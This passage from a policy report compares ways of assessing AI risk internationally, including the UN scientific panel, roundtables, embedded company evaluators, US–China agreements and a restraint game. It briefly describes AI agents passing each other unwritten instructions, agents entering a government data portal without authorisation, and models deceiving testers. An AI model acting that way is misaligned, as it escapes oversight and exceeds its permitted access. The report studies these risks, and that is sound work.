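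In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published in August 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and other specialists in AI and scientific assessment argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous, inclusive and politically accepted at once. The paper grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

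These qualities conflict for practical reasons. Careful review takes months. Each additional country brings knowledge, but also another set of priorities to reconcile. Governments are more likely to accept a text they helped shape, but greater government influence gives other readers more reason to doubt it. The people with the deepest technical knowledge work in a few countries, often for a few companies, so choosing members for expertise alone would leave out most of the world.

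Pouget, Dennis and colleagues therefore proposed two linked reports. The UN would lead a broad one and use its near-universal membership to win political acceptance. Independent scientists would continue the International AI Safety Report, focusing on the risks of advanced AI and limiting governments' involvement in the text. Each report could use the other's work.

Two reports now exist, linked much as the paper proposed. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the safety report partly to complement the UN panel, which cites the safety report. Bengio leads both. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, were senior advisers to the safety report.

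The expected division of labour has been less clear in practice. The UN panel, supposedly the slower and more political body, has worked very quickly, producing its first report in four months and responding to an incident in two. It also emphasises frontier AI, a focus Tucker and colleagues criticise, which brings it close to the safety report's subject. If both reports reach the same conclusion about loss of control, officials should not treat them as independent confirmation, since the same person led both.

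The underlying argument has held up better. The UN panel is inclusive and fast, but it has had little outside review, and its standing with governments rests on the appointment of its members rather than on government approval of its findings. The safety report gets more review but comes out once a year, draws its advisers from fewer countries and commits no government. The IPCC does well on everything except speed. Each body has given up at least one of the four qualities, as the paper predicted. The prediction would be hard to disprove, however, because there is no agreed measure of how much rigour or acceptance is enough.

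The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise while states were negotiating the panel. Experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 member states could review it and add footnotes, so governments could object without changing the scientists' words. The negotiators did not adopt the idea, but it would suit a roundtable that expects some of its official guests to disagree with the text. Each could have a signed footnote of fixed length.

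### Where a roundtable is better, and where it is worse

Roundtables are usually faster than standing scientific bodies, but the advantage is smaller than it seems. The notes from the Athens Roundtable took about two months to appear, as long as the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach. The scan of military AI took three and a half years. A quickly called meeting is of little use to officials if the organisers are slow to publish.

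Access to unpublished knowledge is a more durable advantage of roundtables. An assessment panel needs documents it can cite, so it can't rely on a remark that a company's safety researcher makes over lunch. At a roundtable, the same remark can change which risk the group examines next. A researcher may also admit under the Chatham House Rule that a published test is unreliable, which would be awkward to say as a named reviewer of an international report. The other participants can't check the claim immediately, but they can ask how the researcher knows it and who else has seen the same thing.

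Roundtables also have more room for odd ideas. A member of the UN panel who sees a danger that the other 39 doubt will struggle to get it into a consensus text, whereas the organisers of a scan can publish the same idea as disputed. Most such ideas will come to nothing, which is acceptable for a scan but would damage a scientific panel's reputation.

Readers of a roundtable record usually can't trace the evidence behind its claims, because a phrase like "several participants thought" cites no source. The UN's preliminary report, by contrast, has 386 numbered references, so a sceptical official can check whether a claim rests on a preprint, a company's blog post or a large clinical trial. Roundtable organisers can narrow this gap by asking each participant for one source per issue and labelling the issues that have none.

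Roundtables also have less legitimacy. A government that dislikes a think tank's findings can ask who chose the guests, and often there is no good answer. The UN chose its panel through an open call and a General Assembly vote, which gives governments fewer grounds for ignoring the panel's findings, though it doesn't make the panel more likely to be right.

Lack of continuity is the hardest weakness of roundtables to fix, since few sponsors want to pay for later meetings in a series. Standing bodies have a milder form of the same problem. At the June briefing, Bengio asked member states for money so that the UN panel could keep meeting in person.

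### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies have been another source of early warning. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

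Embedded evaluators can see for themselves some of what roundtable participants only hear about second-hand. They may notice a new kind of failure in a system before the public has used it, and they can check the next day whether it happens again, while a scientific panel would have to wait for somebody to publish. Evaluators can also provide a first-hand account from a named organisation that doesn't work for the developer, which roundtable notes lack.

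However, embedded evaluators have access only because the companies agreed to it, and the companies could end it, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. The two arrangements cover two developers, so they could miss a danger that first appears elsewhere or among a model's users. METR takes part in both, which helps it compare the companies but also means that its blind spots would affect both. Evaluators also tend to look for the failures they have tests for. A horizon scan could suggest others, and its organisers could invite embedded evaluators to explain what they have seen, within the limits of their agreements.

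### Choosing an instrument

The choice depends on what officials are missing. They can go through these questions in order and use the instrument at the first "yes":

1. **Does a body with legal powers already cover the danger?** Send it the evidence. In the EU this means the AI Office or its scientific panel, and for chemical weapons it means the OPCW.
2. **Do companies hold the decisive evidence?** Ask embedded evaluators or a regulator to look. A roundtable would have to rely on what company staff chose to reveal.
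3. **Is there enough published research, but no agreement on what it shows?** Commission a scientific assessment, or use an existing one. The International AI Safety Report suits questions about frontier AI, and the UN panel suits questions that concern many countries and types of harm.
4. **Is the evidence thin, early or scattered among people who have never compared notes?** Hold a roundtable, with private scoring before and after the discussion.

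Governments that need to commit to the findings before they negotiate should add line-by-line approval to the third option and expect it to take years.

Suppose a few engineers have noticed AI agents from different companies passing each other instructions that no human wrote. The engineers should take this to a roundtable because nobody has published anything about it, no regulator has taken responsibility for it, and no single company can see both sides of the exchange. If the meeting produces a measurable indicator, evaluators at two of the companies could look for it in their systems. The UN panel would have something to assess once they had published their results.

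## What experts and states can agree on during geopolitical rivalry

A roundtable about AI agents that pass each other instructions is harder to follow up if one agent comes from an American company and the other from a Chinese one, because the two governments may not agree on what happened in an incident, let alone on a remedy. Governments and scientists have signed many texts about AI risk since 2023, and the lists of signatories give a fairly good idea of where agreement ends.

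### Six kinds of agreement

Agreements get harder as signatories have to give up more.

| Agreement | What a signatory gives up | Furthest point so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Its own choice of words | The OECD's definition of an AI system, which the EU's AI Act largely follows | China, which is not an OECD member |
| Shared list of risks | The option of denying that a risk exists | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Thresholds, tests and deadlines |
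| Joint research priorities | Some control over what its scientists share | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Government signatures and money |
| Incident reporting | Secrecy about its own failures | US–China incident channel, announced in September 2026 | A public definition of "incident" |
| Red lines | A use or capability it might want later | US–Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Most other uses of AI |
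| Verified limits | Secrecy about laboratories and data centres | No agreement yet | An accepted way to check |

The order is only approximate, and states can disagree even about vocabulary. The White House announced in September 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account of their November meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi refers to AI while Trump refers to super intelligence.

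A red line, on the other hand, can be easy to agree on if nobody wants to cross it. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by agreeing.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held eight expert roundtables on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, and published the Bletchley Declaration the same day. Officials had negotiated the text in advance, so the roundtables could not have shaped it, and their chairs issued separate summaries. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Declaration, including the United States and China. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to identify shared risks and develop their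 own policies in response. They set no threshold for dangerous capabilities and did not require anyone to test a model.

In a smaller session on the second day, ten countries, the EU and several leading companies supported a role for governments in testing models before and after release. China did not take part in that session, so it did not reject the idea, but the organisers had evidently decided to discuss testing only among allies.

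The same split appeared at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which AI risks become severe. China attended but did not sign, but Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, joined the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies made there.

The table adds the three summits on military AI, which have a separate series of texts.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China |
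|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, military AI, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, military AI, February 2026 | 35 countries | No | No |
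| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Yes | Yes |

The Paris statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI and hardly mentioned catastrophic risk, but its vague wording did not satisfy Britain or the United States. The British government declined to sign because it thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. No small edit would have satisfied both governments, because Britain wanted more on security and the United States feared more rules.

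Every country that had refused to sign earlier declarations signed the one in New Delhi. It dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic benefits, and the initiatives attached to it were voluntary. The day before its release, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign because the declaration required nothing of it.

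Washington and Beijing have both signed early, general texts and one later text without obligations. In the military AI summits, each more detailed text lost the support of a superpower, but the added detail may not be the only reason. The United States changed government in January 2025, and the new administration might have refused A Coruña's principles however loosely the drafters had worded them.

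### Scientists who went further than their governments

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on much more. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which produced the Beijing red lines, began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Four scientists, two working in the West and two in China, signed a statement there asking leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice in September 2024, a larger group called for international research on verification and for agreements on how countries should prepare for an AI emergency. In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants called for verifiable red lines.

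In less than two years, the scientists had moved from agreeing on budgets to agreeing on verified limits, which no government has accepted. They could do this partly because their signatures committed nobody else. The organisers also invited people who already worried about advanced AI, so the statements show that worried people on both sides agree with one another, but not what most Chinese or American researchers think.

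However, the Chinese signatories in Beijing included people with government ties, such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who leads a committee of experts that advises the government on AI governance.

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 covers technical safety research and leaves out policy. It came from an April meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from eleven countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It sorts the research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release.

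The Consensus identifies research that competitors would want their rivals to have. Aircraft manufacturers compete for sales but share safety information, because a crash of one company's plane frightens the others' passengers too. Some AI research works the same way. If a Chinese laboratory can tell more reliably whether its model is deceiving testers, Americans are safer too. Other safety research is less suitable for sharing. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product or weapon, and writing a test for dangerous biological knowledge may require that knowledge. No government committed to fund joint work in the areas the Consensus identifies.

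Adding diplomats to such a meeting tends to broaden the subject. Globethics, an ethics foundation in Geneva, ran a series of roundtables in 2025 that it called track 2. Diplomats from twelve missions, including China's, attended one of the dinners, which makes that event closer to track 1.5. According to Globethics' *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026), the experts at one session discussed dangers ranging from declining literacy to regulatory capture but did not rank any risk as the most critical, which one participant thought "almost impossible" to do. The record would help a diplomat who is new to the subject, but it contains nothing a negotiator could put in a draft.

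### What 163 delegations agreed in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, although *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes all 193 as sitting at the same table. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

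The governments did not negotiate a text. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, issued a summary instead, listing four areas of "emerging convergence". UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
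- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

It is hard to imagine a delegation opposing any of the four areas of convergence, none of which is a prohibition. Others had asked for much more. In United Nations transcripts, a co-chair of one session recalls that Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Five civil society coalitions wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoria on uses including biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and AI systems that enable lethal force, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

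Child protection is the most concrete subject on the co-chairs' list, and it comes up repeatedly elsewhere. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders adopted a call in June for a safer digital space for minors, with commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated sexual abuse images. They also report that Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva. Governments with very different political systems can support such measures, and adopting them does not put a country behind in a military race. Companies may resist because the measures affect how they design their products.

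Before the Dialogue, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other type of contributor. The preference for safety therefore probably isn't confined to Western organisations, though the people who write to a UN consultation are not a random sample.

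Governments had good reasons for their ranking. According to the UN scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A minister in a country with almost none can't make frontier models safer by regulating developers at home, but can ask for engineers, data and money. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

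Some measures would serve both priorities, capacity-building and safety. If a regulator in Nairobi can test whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Swahili, Kenya has gained capacity and its patients are safer. Organisers hoping to get a safety text through a UN meeting could start with such measures.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) takes a similar approach and supports Costa Rica's suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would adopt shared terms, comparable risk categories, similar documentation and compatible incident reports, and would test models in several languages. The think tank considers these steps technical and achievable amid geopolitical tension, mainly among countries outside the US–Chinese contest, and accepts that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China. Given the argument over "super intelligence",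 the think tank may underestimate how political a shared vocabulary can become.

The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Participants in a Brookings discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that its current mandate covers no meetings after that.

### A vote against the panel, and two rival groups

The consensus behind the UN's scientific panel did not last. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The United States had not demanded changes to the list of members, but it voted against the list, along with Paraguay. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

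The objection was about who should have authority over AI, so better science from the panel won't necessarily answer it. An adviser from the White House science office spoke in Geneva in July, so the United States had not withdrawn completely. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasised adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. By the end of Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement. Chinese officials present WAICO as a platform for sharing innovation. An accompanying Chinese action plan covers eight areas, including security governance.

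The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

Each group offers its members benefits such as chips, secure supply or technical help, and neither is mainly about risk. A government that depends on those benefits has a reason to avoid annoying its patron. An expert from such a country may still speak freely at a roundtable, but the government may not feel as free when it votes on a red line.

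### What Trump and Xi agreed in autumn 2026

The two governments made their main progress on AI in direct talks. They held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September, China's commerce ministry announced (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Later that month, at the Washington summit, Trump and Xi established a regular AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

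The channel addresses a real danger. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that an AI agent found inside its infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack. According to Information Age, OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Australia is an American ally, so China could not count on hearing sooner.

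Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the term meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Before anyone needs the channel, an expert group could write ten hypothetical incidents, ask American and Chinese specialists separately which deserve a call within a day, and then discuss the ones on which they differ. The exercise would not require anyone to reveal secrets.

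States can also suspend a working channel during a crisis, when it matters most. Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but they used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials from both sides held the first meeting of a new group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026.

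Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. In Xinhua's account, Xi wants AI to remain under human control but says nothing specific about military decisions. Public knowledge of the agreement therefore depends heavily on Bessent's description.

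That description is also broad. A commander is "involved" whether they approve a machine's list of 500 targets in ten minutes or examine each target for an hour. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

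### Where the two governments stand in December 2026

The Trump administration rejects international regulation, and Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" during the Shenzhen visit. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers for access to new models up to 30 days before release, but the order explicitly avoids a licensing requirement. The administration is still willing to talk directly to Beijing. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

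China calls for human control of AI, cooperation through the UN and a larger role for its new organisation. It has not published limits it would accept on its own most capable systems or its armed forces.

Chips divide the two governments more sharply than safety does. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The September talks on AI took place within the trade consultations, so a collapse of the truce could interrupt the AI talks too.

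The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for the president to approve talks. If he is right, a Chinese breakthrough might end the talks.

### Why agreement stops where it does

Secrecy prevents the United States and China from comparing evidence. The June executive order set up a classified process for deciding which frontier models it covers, so American officials may be unable to tell Chinese counterparts which systems they worry about. Sharing a good test of hacking ability would also reveal which attacks the testers know. After the September summit, Trump gave another reason for not sharing, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

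Experts may also be unable to depart from their governments' positions. At a seminar in Beijing in July 2026, scholars agreed that no country could deal with frontier AI risks alone, and Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, said the UN was uniquely placed to provide a central platform. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, also quoted a security expert who would not be named and who accused Western governments of "politicized double standards", although anonymity might have allowed a departure from the official line. The newspaper chose which remarks to print, so the discussion may have been more varied than the article suggests.

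Western participants have constraints too. An employee of an AI company cannot reveal an unreleased model's weaknesses, and an American official cannot endorse a UN mandate that the White House has rejected. A convenor can still learn from such people. For example, a participant who can't openly disagree with their government can often tell the convenor which of three draft sentences it would find easiest to accept.

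The dispute behind the anonymous remark shows how one side's caution can look like aggression to the other. Anthropic, an American company, had put tracking code into its programming tool Claude Code to stop rivals from copying its models. A Chinese government database carried a warning of a security backdoor, and Chinese users had reason to object to hidden tracking. Experts compiling a joint incident list could agree on what the code did and still disagree about whether the case belonged on the list.

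Fear of helping the rival is the most direct obstacle to restraint. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," Trump said in September. Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. Keeping a human involved takes time, so either military would give up some speed by keeping the Shenzhen promise.

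States also compete over who sets the agenda. China prefers to work through the UN, where it has many supporters, and through its own organisation, while the United States prefers direct talks and groups it leads. Experts who accept an invitation to Shanghai or Washington can become part of this competition even if they came to discuss biosecurity.

### A toy game about restraint

A simple game shows when a shared warning can change what two rivals do. Two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives country A's payoffs, using invented numbers, and country B's payoffs are the mirror image.

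| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance, as A sees it, that B will restrain. A's expected payoffs are:

- Restrain: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

If *p* is the probability that a country's rival will restrain, restraint is the better choice when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. Both countries would be best off if both restrained, but a country that is only 60% sure its rival will restrain does better by racing.

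Suppose experts convince both governments that a mutual race is more dangerous than they thought, so they lower its value from 2 to 1. Racing is then worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and restraint is better if *p* is above 1/2. The country that was 60% sure the other would restrain should now restrain.

The warning works better if the governments hear it together. If only A's scientists convince their government, A's threshold falls to 1/2, but A has no new reason to think that B will show restraint. If each government knows that the other has accepted the warning, *p*, the probability each assigns to the other's restraint, may rise as the threshold falls. This is a good argument for meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, since separate national reports with the same findings would not have the same effect.

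The result changes if winning is more valuable, for example if the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. If experts again reduce the value of a mutual race to 1, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, still one point more than restraint. Even a country certain that its rival will show restraint does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4.

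In this version, experts' warnings could work only by making victory look less valuable, which would mean persuading leaders that even the winner could lose control of the system it had built. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made an argument of this kind in November when he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. It would not be enough to make a mutual race look worse than restraining alone. A country that expected its rival to race would then back down, but each would still want the other to do so first.

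Verification can also make restraint the better choice. Suppose B restrains, and inspectors would catch A racing with probability *q*, early enough for B to join the race. A then expects 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q* from cheating and 4 from restraint, so A does better by restraining when *q* is above 1/3. If the experts have also reduced the value of a mutual race to 1, the threshold falls to 1/4. Inspection can therefore deter cheating without being perfect, and a credible warning from experts lowers the detection rate it needs.

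Real governments do not know their payoffs, and leaders within one government disagree about them. Companies also race for their own reasons. The game still helps an organiser decide what to put on the agenda. If both governments mainly fear a mutual disaster, a joint statement about the danger can help. If either thinks it can win safely, experts would do better to work on detection.

### What the history of expert contacts supports

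In a 1992 article, the American political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He argued that leaders facing a technical problem they don't understand may not know what their interests are. Experts can then influence how a government defines those interests, particularly if some of them take posts in its ministries. This is the best-known reply to a sceptic who might conclude from the preceding discussion that scientists agree where governments have little at stake, and that governments sign only what they would have done anyway.

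Haas's main case was the Mediterranean, where states including Israel and several of its Arab opponents joined a UN-backed plan against marine pollution in the mid-1970s. Algeria's government at first suspected that pollution control would hold back its industry, but later supported it. Haas attributed such changes largely to marine scientists who had gained influence at home. The UN programme had also given laboratories in poorer countries equipment and training, which strengthened the people who later pressed for controls. Governments that put capacity-building first in Geneva might follow a similar path if the help includes people who can test AI systems.

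The comparison has limits. Polluting the sea faster doesn't help a state win a war, so Algeria's payoffs were closer to the first version of the game than to the one with the larger prize. AI specialists also share fewer beliefs about cause and effect than marine scientists did, as the spread of answers in the Delphi study shows. And researchers who choose cases where cooperation succeeded can easily overestimate what the experts contributed.

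Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because military advantage was at stake. The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War and elsewhere met as private individuals in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Soviet participants needed official approval to attend and could hardly criticise Moscow in public, but several had access to Soviet leaders and could pass American arguments on to them. A delegate who never departs from the official line can still be useful in this way.

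The nuclear test ban is the clearest example. In the early 1960s, the superpowers could not agree on how to detect secret underground explosions. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed automatic earthquake recorders, or "black boxes", on each other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to John F. Kennedy that December. But Khrushchev offered only two or three on-site inspections a year, and Kennedy wanted at least seven. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect from outside, but underground testing continued.

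Historians also credit these contacts with helping to persuade Soviet officials that missile defences could speed up the arms race, an idea behind the 1972 treaty that limited them. Adler, in the same journal issue as Haas, traced how American thinking about arms control reached Moscow partly through such meetings. But by 1972 the United States was building its own missile defence, and both governments had reasons to avoid the expense, so Soviet leaders might have signed the treaty even without hearing from the scientists.

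Letters and participants' accounts provide fairly good evidence that private meetings carried particular ideas into governments. The evidence on whether the treaties depended on those meetings is much weaker, since the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout also pushed leaders towards the test ban. Pugwash and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which shows how highly the Norwegian committee valued their work but doesn't establish that it caused the treaties. The world's nuclear stockpile meanwhile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

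Such contacts can also break off. Chinese scientists attended the first Pugwash conference but stopped coming after 1960 and did not return until 1985, which left the network without a working link to one of the nuclear powers. Organisers of AI dialogues can reduce this risk by alternating meetings between China and elsewhere, as IDAIS has done, and by bringing in younger researchers before the best-known ones retire.

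Between summits, such a group could work on a modern equivalent of the black boxes, perhaps a sealed device that records how a data centre uses its chips without revealing the model being trained. American and Chinese engineers could try to defeat one another's designs on a small test system that holds no secrets, and publish how often they succeeded. Their results would give negotiators a first estimate of *q*. The engineers should also record how many inspections each design would need, because in 1963 the leaders had the outline of a technical solution but failed to agree on the number of inspections.
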